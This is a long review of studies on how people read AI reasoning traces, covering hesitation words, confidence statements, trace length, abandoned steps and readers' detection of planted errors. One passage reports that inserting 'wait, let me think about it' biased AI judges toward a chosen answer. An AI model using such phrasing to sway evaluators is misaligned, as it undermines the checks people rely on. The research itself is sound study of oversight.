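Someone who reads "wait" in a trace may think the system is checking its work and conclude that its final answer is more reliable. They may instead take the word as a sign of uncertainty, since a model that had to reconsider once may still be wrong. Or they may lose track of the reasoning because it changes direction so often.

People who see self-corrections as a sign of care will probably accept more answers, while those who see them as a sign of uncertainty will probably accept fewer. Neither group will get better at telling right answers from wrong ones unless self-corrections are more common with one than with the other. People who find self-corrections confusing may stop reading the trace and judge the answer in another way, for example by its tone or by what they already believed.

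One participant in the experiment by Sun and colleagues found it most helpful "when AI corrects itself and corrects its answer". A few participants in *ReTrace* reported doubt instead, and some in *When the Chain Breaks* reported confusion. We can't tell from these remarks how many readers react in each way, or whether their reactions change which answers they accept.

### One sentence about confidence

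Sun and colleagues recruited 68 people online for a fact-checking task. Each participant entered six questions the researchers had chosen, such as whether Miami is a city on the American West Coast. For each question, participants saw the AI's answer and a short step-by-step explanation, then decided whether to accept the answer.

Half of the explanations were sound and half contained a planted error. Each ended with a confident sentence (such as "I am confident in my reasoning") or an unsure one ("I am not fully sure about my thinking process"), or had neither. Every participant saw all six combinations. The researchers also showed the explanation to one group with the answer, to another after a brief delay that depended on the explanation's length, and to a third only when they pressed a button.

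| | Confident ending | No such ending | Unsure ending | Sound explanation | Flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Trust in the AI system (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.87 | 3.64 |
| Answers accepted | 96% | 91% | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 | 5.77 | 5.47 |

Going by the published means and standard deviations, the confident and unsure endings differed by about 0.4 standard deviations on both kinds of trust and 0.45 on people's confidence in their decision. Sound and flawed explanations differed by less, 0.2 to 0.3. This comparison is a little unfair because the two endings are opposites. Compared with no such ending, either one changed trust by about 0.2 standard deviations, so a single sentence about confidence affected trust nearly as much as a factual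 error in the reasoning.

The unsure ending had a clearer effect on trust in the information than the confident ending did. It lowered this trust compared with both the confident ending (p < 0.001) and neither ending (p < 0.05). The paper reports no significant difference between the confident ending and neither ending. For trust in the system, all three conditions differed significantly. The 12-percentage-point gap in acceptance between the confident and unsure endings is about 16 out of 136 decisions.

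The experiment can't show whether the unsure sentence made people more careful or only more negative, because the AI's answers were probably all correct. The researchers describe planting errors only in the explanations, and the flawed explanation in the printed example places Miami in California but still concludes, correctly, that it isn't on the West Coast. If so, the acceptance figures cover only correct answers, and there is no acceptance rate for wrong answers to compare them with. People rejected 16% of the answers after an unsure ending. Those answers would all have been correct, but people might also have rejected more wrong answers if there had been any.

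Sun and colleagues warn that a confident tone can lead people to trust weak reasoning. This is plausible, since the endings were unrelated to whether the explanation was sound. However, the published averages show the effects of the ending and the error only separately, so we can't tell from them whether a confident ending made people overlook the error. They also claim that flawed explanations reduced trust more than showing no explanation would have. The study can't support this because every participant had access to an explanation, even those who had to press a button to open it.

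Timing had no significant effect on any measure. Trust in the information averaged 3.92 when the explanation came with the answer, 3.91 when it came after a delay, and 4.03 when people had to press a button. But each participant saw only one kind of timing, so each group had about 23 people if the groups were equal. The true difference between the first two groups could be as large as 0.4 points in either direction, about the same as the gap between the confident and unsure endings. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that wording has an effect than that timing has none.

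### How far does this apply to "wait"?

A closing statement of confidence applies to the whole explanation, whereas "wait" usually applies to one step, and the lines after it often resolve the doubt. A reader might well distrust an explanation that ends with "I am not fully sure" but approve of one with "wait" in the middle.

The flawed explanation about Miami is almost a self-correction. It places the city in California, then continues with "Despite that" and puts it on the Atlantic, without marking the first statement as wrong. Several participants disliked contradictions like this, and one said that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer "made me more wary". If the text had read "Wait, Miami is in Florida, not California", some of them might have taken the same reversal for careful checking.

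One study of social chatbots gives some reason to think that self-corrections make a trace look more careful. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared a chatbot correcting its own mistake with an expert or a webpage correcting it. People found the chatbot more credible when it corrected itself, and took this as a sign of honesty and continuous learning. But this comparison doesn't show whether people trust a chatbot more for making and correcting a mistake than for making none, which is the question that matters for a trace.

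Hesitation words can influence judgments even when they add no information, but the evidence comes from AI models acting as judges. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had models choose between answers. Reasoning models chose the later answer significantly more often when the researchers inserted "wait, let me think about it" between the options. The researchers call this "superficial reflection bias" and attribute it to training that favours text resembling reasoning.

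That explanation is uncertain. The researchers discovered the bias after noticing that reasoning models tended to prefer whichever option came later. But when models compared two responses, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family as R1, preferred the later one more strongly than R1 did on all four sets of questions. Something other than reasoning training must therefore contribute to this preference, and it may also contribute to the effect of "wait". People may not respond to the phrase as models do.

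### Is a longer wait a sign of care?

Visible thinking time is just as ambiguous. Tan and colleagues found that people rated answers as more thoughtful after a longer wait, and slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 vs. 6.19 out of 7, p = 0.021). But about one in seven of those who commented on the delay suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection or an inefficient model. This suspicion was most common after the longest waits and among people who had asked for advice.

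People also disagreed about the five-second thinking display that Cox and colleagues tested. One participant trusted that the chatbot "was taking its time to answer me seriously", while another was irritated that it took too long. The display contained no self-corrections, so neither participant was reacting to them.

Longer thinking is not a reliable sign of better judgment either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models on estimates, trade-offs and choices in which the wording can sway the answer. Each question had a neutral version and one designed to trigger a bias. No reasoning model in any family was less biased than the model it was compared with, and no model reliably became less biased as it thought for longer. On questions like these, a person who trusts an answer more because the model thought for longer is probably making a mistake.

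### An experiment that would separate the cues

To isolate hesitation words from self-corrections, an experimenter could write four versions of the same trace. For the coat problem, they might look like this:

| | Without hesitation words | With hesitation words |
|---|---|---|
| Without a self-correction | The cut leaves 60. 25% of 60 is 15, so the coat costs 75. | The cut leaves 60. Hmm, wait. 25% of 60 is 15, so the coat costs 75. |
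| With a self-correction | The changes cancel, so the coat costs 80. That is wrong, because the rise applies to 60. 25% of 60 is 15, so the coat costs 75. | The changes cancel, so the coat costs 80. Wait, the rise applies to 60. 25% of 60 is 15, so the coat costs 75. |

The versions with a self-correction are longer, so the others would need harmless extra text to match, such as a restatement of the problem. Half of the answers should be wrong, again with four versions each. In some of these, the self-correction should lead away from the right answer, as happened when R1 reached 720 in the seating problem and then moved on to 240. To test thinking time as well, the experimenter could show each version after either 2 or 20 seconds.

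Participants would judge whether each answer was correct, and say whether the trace seemed careful, unsure or confusing. If "wait" only makes an answer look better checked, people should accept more right answers and more wrong ones, with no improvement in d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart. If the word is a useful warning, they should accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones.

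Such an experiment would be affordable because it could use just 200 people. If each person judged 16 answers, two right and two wrong in each of the four versions, there would be 400 judgments of wrong answers per version. Assuming the judgments were independent, that would give about an 80% chance of detecting a change in acceptance from 50% to 60%. Testing the two waiting times separately would take about twice as many people.

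### Is there any thought behind the words?

Some researchers object to the human-sounding wording itself. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that "hmm", "aha" and "wait a minute" make a trace resemble a person's rough notes but don't show that the model uses these words for a similar purpose. Models learn from human writing, so they may just imitate how people write when they work something out. People then look at a few places in a long trace, see familiar phrases, and assume the reasoning is sound.

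Kambhampati and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek's "aha moment", a passage in which a model in training seemed to have a sudden insight. A person who exclaims "aha" has usually just changed their mind, but they argue that when a model produces the word, the only change is that the text it continues from is one token longer.

The usual reply is that such passages help the model reach its answer. A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so one more token can change what follows. In human writing, "wait" often comes before a correction, so a model that has written the word may be more likely to write a correction next, whether or not it has anything like a person's doubts. In the coat trace, the passage after "Wait" changes the answer from 80 to 75. Kim and colleagues (2026), whom Kambhampati and colleagues cite as an opposing view, go further and suggest that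 shifts between voices in a trace help explain why reasoning models do well.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing a trace improves performance, and they don't criticize research into how it does so. But they argue that the text doesn't have to make sense to help. In one of their group's experiments, a model learned to find paths through mazes from examples that included the log of a search algorithm. When the researchers paired every training maze with the log from a different maze, the trained model still solved new mazes about as well as before. Its accuracy dropped only when they mixed correct and swapped logs. They suggest that the model can learn from a meaningless pattern as long as it is consistent.

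The result shows that a trace can help a model without describing a valid solution. It is weaker evidence about R1's self-corrections, because the maze model learned from formal search logs, while R1 writes ordinary language and developed much of its style through rewards for correct answers. However, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's training method divides the reward for the final answer equally among all tokens, which encourages longer texts whether or not the extra text helps. If they are right, the spread of "wait" during training is not good evidence that the word was useful.

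The two sides disagree more about models than about readers. The word "wait" could change what a model writes next and still mislead a reader who takes it as a sign of careful thought. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that traces seem to help models, and that researchers may be able to work out how, but denies that the text carries meaning for end users. This denial goes too far if it means that readers can learn nothing from a trace, because they can check a line of arithmetic whatever role it played inside the model.

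Kambhampati and colleagues also claim that human-sounding traces, with words like "hmm" and "aha", create false trust. This is possible but untested. They cite the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues as evidence that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but that experiment found no such increase with full traces and did not compare human-sounding traces with neutral ones.

They advise verifying the answer itself instead of judging it by how the trace sounds. Someone who reads the trace can treat its rechecks the same way, by looking at what comes after the "wait". The final check in the coat trace (0.75 × 1.25 × 80) calculates the answer a second way, and anyone with a calculator can repeat it. The rechecks in the robe trace only reconsider what "half that much" means.

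## How well does the quality of a trace predict whether the answer is correct?

A sound trace can be strong evidence that an answer is right, but a flawed trace is weaker evidence that it is wrong. In one experiment with mazes, 97% of sound traces led to right answers. Only 10% of flawed traces led to right answers at first, but this rose to 53% after the kind of training that reasoning models receive. In another experiment, with questions about short texts, a sound trace was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

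Wrong answers also tend to have longer traces, with more abandoned attempts. These differences are clear on average, but many right answers have long traces too.

### Sound and flawed traces, right and wrong answers

A trace is sound if its steps are correct and lead to its conclusion. For the coat problem, whose answer is 75 euros, there are four possible combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
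|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 25% of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. 25% of 60 is 15. Answer: 75. | 25% of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. 25% of 60 is 15, which makes 75. Answer: 80. |
| Flawed trace | Each change costs 2.50 euros, so the two together cost 5. Answer: 75. | The two changes cancel. Answer: 80. |

Someone who judges answers by checking traces needs sound traces to come mostly with right answers and flawed traces mostly with wrong ones.

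Suppose a reader judges every trace correctly, accepts every answer with a sound trace, and rejects the rest. The reader's correct acceptance rate, H, is the share of right answers that have a sound trace, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that have one. If H is 90% and F is 10%, the reader judges 90% of the answers correctly. If H is 60%, F is 50%, and half of the answers are right, the reader judges only 55% correctly. If H and F are equal, even perfect checking of the steps can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

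Real readers miss errors, so they will usually do worse than this. They can do better only if they use the trace in another way, for example by taking an idea from it and solving the problem themselves.

### Mazes in which a program can check every step

Nobody can reliably check thousands of R1's traces step by step, because they are long and in ordinary language. *Beyond Semantics*, which reports the maze experiments mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by training small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch on 30-by-30 grids. The models learned from 500,000 mazes, each paired with a correct path and a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm. The log lists every cell the algorithm adds to its candidates and every cell it finishes exploring.

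A program then checked the traces the trained models wrote. It marked a trace as flawed if, for instance, the trace went through a wall or led to a different path from the one the model gave as its answer.

One model trained on cave-like mazes with randomly placed walls. On five types of maze, between 81% and 93% of its right answers had a sound trace. The paper concludes that soundness is not a reliable predictor of a right answer, since the figure would otherwise be 100%. But this is a very strict standard, and the figure leaves out the wrong answers. The paper's error counts make it possible to work out all four combinations, here for the five types of maze together:

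| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trace, right answer | 38.7% | 32.4% |
| Sound trace, wrong answer | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Flawed trace, right answer | 6.1% | 35.7% |
| Flawed trace, wrong answer | 54.2% | 31.4% |
| Share of sound traces with a right answer | 97% | 99% |
| Share of flawed traces with a right answer | 10% | 53% |

Before reinforcement learning, a reader who accepted only answers with sound traces would have judged 93% of answers correctly. After the researchers trained the model to produce right answers, using the same reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1, this reader would have judged only 64% correctly. Accepting every answer would have done slightly better, at 68%. A sound trace still almost always came with a right answer, but a flawed trace was now almost no help in predicting whether the answer was right.

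One explanation is that the reward did not depend on the steps, so the model could improve its answers while its traces got worse. But traces don't always get worse when answers improve. A second model, trained on mazes without loops, also solved more mazes after reinforcement learning, and about 98% of its correct answers on such mazes still had sound traces.

Part of the link between sound traces and right answers comes from how the program checks traces. A legal search that reaches the goal contains a valid path, and the program counts a trace as flawed if the answer differs from that path. Before reinforcement learning, 6.7% of the cave-maze model's responses had this mismatch as their first error. Even if those traces were counted as sound, at least 83% of sound traces would have led to a right answer.

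The models trained on logs from the wrong mazes are the extreme case. None of their traces were sound, but many of their answers were right, so a reader could not tell which answers to accept by checking the traces.

Right answers also came with flawed traces more often on harder mazes. The researchers trained another model on mazes whose search logs had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in this range, it found a path 68% of the time, and 88% of its right answers had sound traces. On mazes with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a path only 16% of the time, and 52% of its right answers had sound traces. Someone who rejected every answer with a flawed trace would reject almost half of the right answers on the hardest mazes.

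### Questions about short texts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested how well trace quality predicts correct answers on questions people might ask a chatbot. They gave each training question a two-step trace, with first the type of question and then the relevant part of the text. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and checked both steps of the traces the models wrote.

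One question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked in 1965 and 1966, while he was also at Haigazian University. The right answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A Llama model trained on deliberately wrong traces cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 in its trace, then gave the museum as its answer. A reader who checked the dates would have had good reason to reject the correct answer.

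Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of models trained on correct traces, first overall and then when they wrote a sound trace. The second number is right only if the paper's figures for wrong answers after sound traces are shares of the sound traces, which is the only reading that fits the paper's accuracy tables.

| Right answers: overall / after a sound trace | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
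|---|---|---|
| Timing of events in a person's life | 39.6% / 48.2% | 52.9% / 57.2% |
| Questions from Bing searches | 33.7% / 5.2% | 26.3% / 6.9% |
| Simple stories | 94.4% / 94.5% | 94.4% / 95.5% |

A sound trace made a right answer somewhat more likely on the timing questions but made almost no difference on the simple stories. On those stories, both models picked out the right facts only about a quarter of the time but still answered correctly.

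The result for the Bing questions is strange, because finding the right paragraph shouldn't make a wrong answer more likely. Perhaps the questions whose paragraphs were easiest to find had answers that were hard to word the way the scoring required.

The paper reports that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. This appears to be a share of all problems, including those with flawed traces. If so, the figure is low partly because many traces were flawed, and correct traces led to correct solutions more than 28% of the time.

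Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy were independent. The test statistics, 0.34 and 2.93, were below the 3.84 needed for significance, which they took as proof of independence. But a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no link. They also ran the test on the models they had trained to write wrong traces before right answers, so those traces had little chance of being informative.

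### Do small models tell us about large ones?

These experiments show that a model can give right answers after flawed traces, but they don't show how often large reasoning models do so. The small models learned to copy traces in a rigid format, and for some tasks they didn't need a trace, so it didn't have to be sound for the answer to be right. When Bhambri and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the timing questions, it got 82.9% right without traces, 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with wrong ones.

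A larger model in *Beyond Semantics* also showed a much closer link between sound traces and correct answers on familiar problems. *Beyond Semantics* trained this model, Qwen3-8B, on search logs rewritten as English sentences. It solved every maze of the kind it had trained on, and every trace was sound. On one type of cave-like maze it had not seen, it solved 53%, and only a third of those correct answers had sound traces. The link may therefore depend more on how familiar a problem is than on the size of the model. But the familiar mazes were not a demanding test, because Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of them even when trained without logs.

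There is also evidence that R1's traces help produce its answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, replaced the trace with a one-sentence statement that the thinking was finished. This lowered accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by about 5 percentage points for the full R1 and about 10 points for three small models distilled from it. In the distilled models, altering the internal activity that corresponded to key words in the trace could also change the answer.

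In these models, the trace contributes to the answer, but it can help even when its reasoning is unsound. Properly testing whether trace quality predicts correctness in large models would require people to check the steps of many ordinary-language traces, with both right and wrong answers.

### Are longer traces more often wrong?

A trace's length is easier to measure than its soundness because no one has to judge the steps. *U-Space* (2026) compared traces from three models on four sets of questions. The typical trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the typical one for a right answer. But the lengths overlapped a great deal, and the paper warns that length isn't enough to judge a single answer.

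Some of this difference comes from traces that hit a length limit before the model reaches an answer. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that, on six sets of mathematics problems, longer responses were more often wrong even when they were complete and well below the limit. The pattern was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained on examples.

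Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested whether response length could be used to decide when to call in a human expert. Three reasoning models answered 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The researchers passed the problems with the longest responses to an imaginary expert who is always right, and measured the models' error rate on the rest.

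This worked well for Qwen3-235B. Without the expert, its error rate was 2.8%, or 14 errors. Handing over the 7.5% of problems with the longest responses lowered the rate on the rest to about 1%, so about 9 of the 14 errors must have been among those 38 or so responses. Roughly three quarters of the long responses were still right. A user who checked the answers with long traces would have caught most of the errors, but rejecting all of those answers would usually have been wrong.

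For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when the expert took a fifth of the problems, and most of the gain came from the first 7.5%. For OpenAI's o3, giving the expert the problems with the longest responses did not help. Accuracy fell somewhat on o3's longest responses, but less than for the other two models. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that OpenAI may have optimized o3's thinking in ways that make length less informative. o3 used about 2,200 tokens per problem, while the other models each used roughly 10,000. But o3 made only 19 errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

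The result for o3 suggests that a label such as "Thought for 40 seconds" may be a useful warning with one model and nearly useless with another.

### Is it the length or the difficulty?

Models tend to write more about hard problems and also get more of them wrong. Long traces could therefore come with wrong answers more often even if their length did no harm. Zellinger and Thomson compare this to a hospital that gives its strongest medicine to its sickest patients, who die more often than other patients even if the medicine helps them.

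Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* that difficulty affects length. They had two models with 1.5 billion parameters answer each mathematics problem ten times. One of them, DeepScaleR, averaged about 1,700 tokens on MATH problems that both models always got right, and about 2,800 on those that only DeepScaleR always got right. The second group was presumably harder, and DeepScaleR wrote more on it even though it made no errors.

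Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing several answers to the same problem. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models distilled from R1. They kept only the problems that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than correct responses to the same problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter model.

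Difficulty can't explain these gaps, but responses that never reached an answer may inflate them. The paper's other evaluations cut responses off at 16,000 tokens, and it prints the end of one very long trace that had collapsed into little more than the word "Wait". A reader could distrust such a trace without measuring its length.

When Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each problem by length, accuracy was usually highest for responses slightly longer than the shortest. The shortest response was the most accurate in only one of the four comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model did best with its fourth-shortest responses.

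Length may also reflect how unfamiliar a problem is. *Beyond Semantics* measured a maze's difficulty by the number of steps A\* needs to solve it. The rank correlation between difficulty and trace length was 0.98 on mazes like those the loop-free model had trained on, but 0.02 on cave-like mazes. The researchers also gave the model 100 trivial grids with no maze in them. It solved only 5 and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. A long trace can therefore be a warning even if the question looks easy.

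### Abandoned steps

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked for a better predictor than length. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, for 300 questions from American mathematics competitions and 198 hard science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the attempts that the trace had abandoned. The researchers then calculated

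failed-step fraction = (number of abandoned steps) / (number of all steps).

The coat trace has about four steps: the idea that the changes cancel, the cut to 60, the rise to 75, and the final check. It abandons only the first, so its failed-step fraction is 1/4.

The researchers compared each trace only with other traces for the same question. In all ten models, and for both mathematics and science, traces with a smaller fraction of failed steps had correct answers more often. Length also predicted correctness in most models, but less consistently. The links were clearest on the harder mathematics questions.

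With thousands of traces per model, even a weak link can be statistically significant, so a practical test is more informative. Feng and colleagues generated 64 responses to each problem from the 2025 AIME competition and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This improved accuracy by up to 10%, more than picking by length did. When they deleted the abandoned attempts from traces with wrong answers, the models became substantially more likely to answer correctly. A failed attempt may therefore lead to errors even after the model has abandoned it.

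*LongReasonArena* (2025) found something similar in long tasks. Failed traces averaged 1.03 "harmful oscillations", compared with 0.2 in successful traces. In a harmful oscillation, the model returns to shaky or wrong ideas.

But people can't use these measures as easily as software can. A program can generate 64 answers and pick the best, while a user normally has one trace and doesn't know how many false starts are typical for the question. The failed-step fraction also doesn't count mistakes, so a trace that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning anything scores zero. Summaries often leave out failed attempts, so someone reading one may not be able to see this signal at all.

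### Self-checks and hedging

More checking in a trace is often associated with wrong answers, though some readers take self-corrections as a sign of care. Feng and colleagues measured the share of each trace that reviews earlier work instead of moving forward. They used another model to label the passages, and its labels agreed with people's 90% of the time. For most of the ten models, traces with more review were correct less often than other traces for the same question.

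Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics problems, where its answers were more often correct when the traces contained more review. Some DeepSeek models showed the same pattern on easier questions. A reader would therefore need to know the model and the kind of question before drawing any conclusion from the amount of review.

Hedging words, which express uncertainty, may be a slightly better sign of a wrong answer than self-corrections, though the evidence is thin. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared traces on two tasks, controlling for trace length, model and problem. On one task, traces with wrong answers had about 0.4 more hedging words per 1,000 characters (p < 0.001). On the other, the difference was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The frequency of self-corrections did not differ significantly between right and wrong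 answers on either task.

A difference of 0.4 words per 1,000 characters is also too small for a reader to notice. Repeated phrases were no more reliable, because they were more common with wrong answers on one task but not on the other.

### Other tasks and newer models

Most of these results come from mathematics, and they don't fully apply to other work. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) counted the steps that models took to solve programming problems. Across all tasks, successful and failed attempts differed by no more than one step in most models. The difference was larger on hard tasks, but the best number of steps depended on the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of steps was only weakly linked to success, even on hard tasks.

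Longer traces can also go with better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models were slightly better at working out what causes what in a text when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of texts with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest, where 1 is a perfect score. For Kimi K2, the correlation between length and score was 0.17, so length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in score. Perhaps finding many causal links takes more writing, so a short trace is a sign of missed links.

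A model's uncertainty may predict errors better than anything in the text of its trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured this uncertainty at each point in the trace and found that the way it changed strongly predicted whether answers in mathematics and logic were correct. The uncertainty comes from the model's internal calculations, so people can't see it by reading the trace.

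## Can readers find the faulty step in a trace?

Readers can often find a planted error in an explanation of a few steps, if they can check the steps against the question. They usually don't notice when a needed step is missing. No study seems to have tested whether ordinary readers can find errors in unedited traces of thousands of words.

### Three ways to spoil an explanation

In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people recruited online each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment. They saw a picture, a short description of the situation, the model's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Half of the verdicts were wrong, meaning they differed from the label in the researchers' dataset.

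GPT-4V wrote the explanations on request, and another model and two people checked that they were sound. The researchers then altered one important sentence in some of them. Suppose a photo shows a woman leaving a café with an umbrella that has a man's name on it. The (invented) explanation mentions the name, infers that the umbrella isn't hers, and concludes that she acted wrongly. The three kinds of error might look like this:

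- An omission deletes the inference that the umbrella isn't hers.
- A contradiction changes it to "so the umbrella is hers" but keeps the conclusion.
- A hallucination adds a detail that isn't in the photo, such as the owner running after her.

Two people checked 120 of the altered explanations. The intended error was there in 95.8% of them, and 3.3% had another error as well.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error" and then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

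| Planted error | Reported an error | With a correct verdict | With a wrong verdict | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

About six in ten people missed the omissions, compared with three in ten for contradictions. Discrimination (d′) was about 0.75 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for hallucinations. These values are calculated from the first column, using reports of an error in place of accepted answers.

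At these rates, readers' reports wouldn't be very reliable if errors were less common. If one explanation in five had an omission and the rest were sound, 61% of reported errors would be false alarms.

Participants also didn't have to say where the error was, so someone who objected to a correct sentence in a flawed explanation still counted as having detected the planted error. The 15.5% who reported an error in a sound explanation give a rough idea of how often this could have happened.

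### Do people judge the reasoning or the verdict?

People were more likely to report an error in an explanation when its verdict was wrong, whether or not the researchers had planted one. When the explanation was sound, only 4% of people reported an error if the verdict was correct, compared with 27% if it was wrong.

A wrong verdict didn't clearly make people better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. When the verdict was correct, people reported an error 27 percentage points more often for explanations with omissions than for sound ones. When the verdict was wrong, the difference was 21 points. For contradictions, the difference was 51 points with a correct verdict and 55 with a wrong one. People who disagree with a verdict may assume that the reasoning contains a mistake, which is reasonable but doesn't help them find it.

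Finding the faulty step also depends on having an opinion about the verdict. Most people have an opinion about taking someone else's umbrella. Readers in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues mostly had no opinion about the answers, so a wrong one gave them little reason to look harder at the trace.

Trust and agreement with the verdict were closely correlated (r = 0.82), while people who reported an error tended to trust the system less (r = −0.45). The paper's conclusion that users often equate trust with agreement is well supported, but its claim that they do so regardless of flaws in the reasoning goes too far. Among people who saw a correct verdict, flawed reasoning lowered trust, which averaged 4.45 with a sound explanation, 3.72 with an omission and 3.10 with a contradiction.

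People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23). People who reported an error trusted it less, with an average rating of 1.99. But the experiment didn't control who noticed the error, and someone who disliked the verdict may have been more likely both to report an error and to distrust the system.

Readers were most likely to miss an error and still agree with the verdict or trust the system when the error was an omission. The paper's main text reports that this happened in 27.5% of cases with an omission, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13% with a hallucination. Its appendix seems to use the same definition but reports 42% for omissions with correct verdicts and 35% for omissions with wrong ones, which can't average 27.5%. Omissions have the highest rate in both versions, but how high is uncertain.

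### Does confident wording hide errors?

The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some had words like "might" and "perhaps", others had "likely" or "suggests", and a third group had "definitely" or "it is evident that".

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
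| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The odds that someone reported an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording (logistic regression coefficient −0.49, odds ratio 0.61, p < 0.05). Agreement and trust didn't change significantly.

The paper takes this as evidence that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice flaws. But the percentages in the table appear to include the sound explanations, because people reported errors in 58% of the flawed ones on average, so confident wording may also have prevented some false alarms. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording hid some real errors, but a breakdown of d′ by tone would be better evidence.

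Sun and colleagues found that an explicit statement of confidence at the end of an explanation did raise trust. Perhaps people notice a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning" more than they notice a few adverbs. *Critical or Compliant?* also asked people to look for errors before they rated their trust, which may have made them less impressed by the tone.

### Why are omissions hard to notice?

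Contradictions and invented details appear in the trace, but to notice an omission, the reader has to think of the missing step, which may require working through the argument independently.

Some of the omissions may not have seemed like errors, though, because people often leave out obvious steps. Participants were asked about "a factual or logical error", so someone who noticed a gap could reasonably have answered no. The paper acknowledges that participants may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. The 39.4% figure may therefore underestimate how many people noticed the omission.

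AI models had the same difficulty. Six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the hallucinations. In a separate test, the researchers varied the question they gave the model that judged the explanations:

| Who looked for errors, and how | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
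|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, asked if there was any error | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Model, asked the same | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Model, given definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, also told to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The definitions more than doubled the share of omissions the model found, without causing more false alarms. But telling the model specifically to look for missing premises made it flag half of the sound explanations. The researchers also point out that this kind of help only works for errors someone has anticipated. It would be worth testing whether the definitions help people too.

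Omissions may also be the most common error in practice. GPT-5.2 reviewed explanations that six models had written for 200 scenarios, and the paper reports omissions in about 56% to 68% of them. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations had any error. The higher figures may be shares of the errors rather than of the explanations. GPT-5.2 was also judging its own explanations along with the other models'.

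### Pointing to the right step

Lim and colleagues planted errors in some of their explanations and asked participants, recruited in university classes, to point to the faulty step. Participants could choose a step, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Noticed a problem in a faulty text | Chose the right step, among those who chose one | Flagged a sound text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
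| Simple step-by-step explanation | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Most common result of several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then steps (Plan-and-Solve) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| General template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

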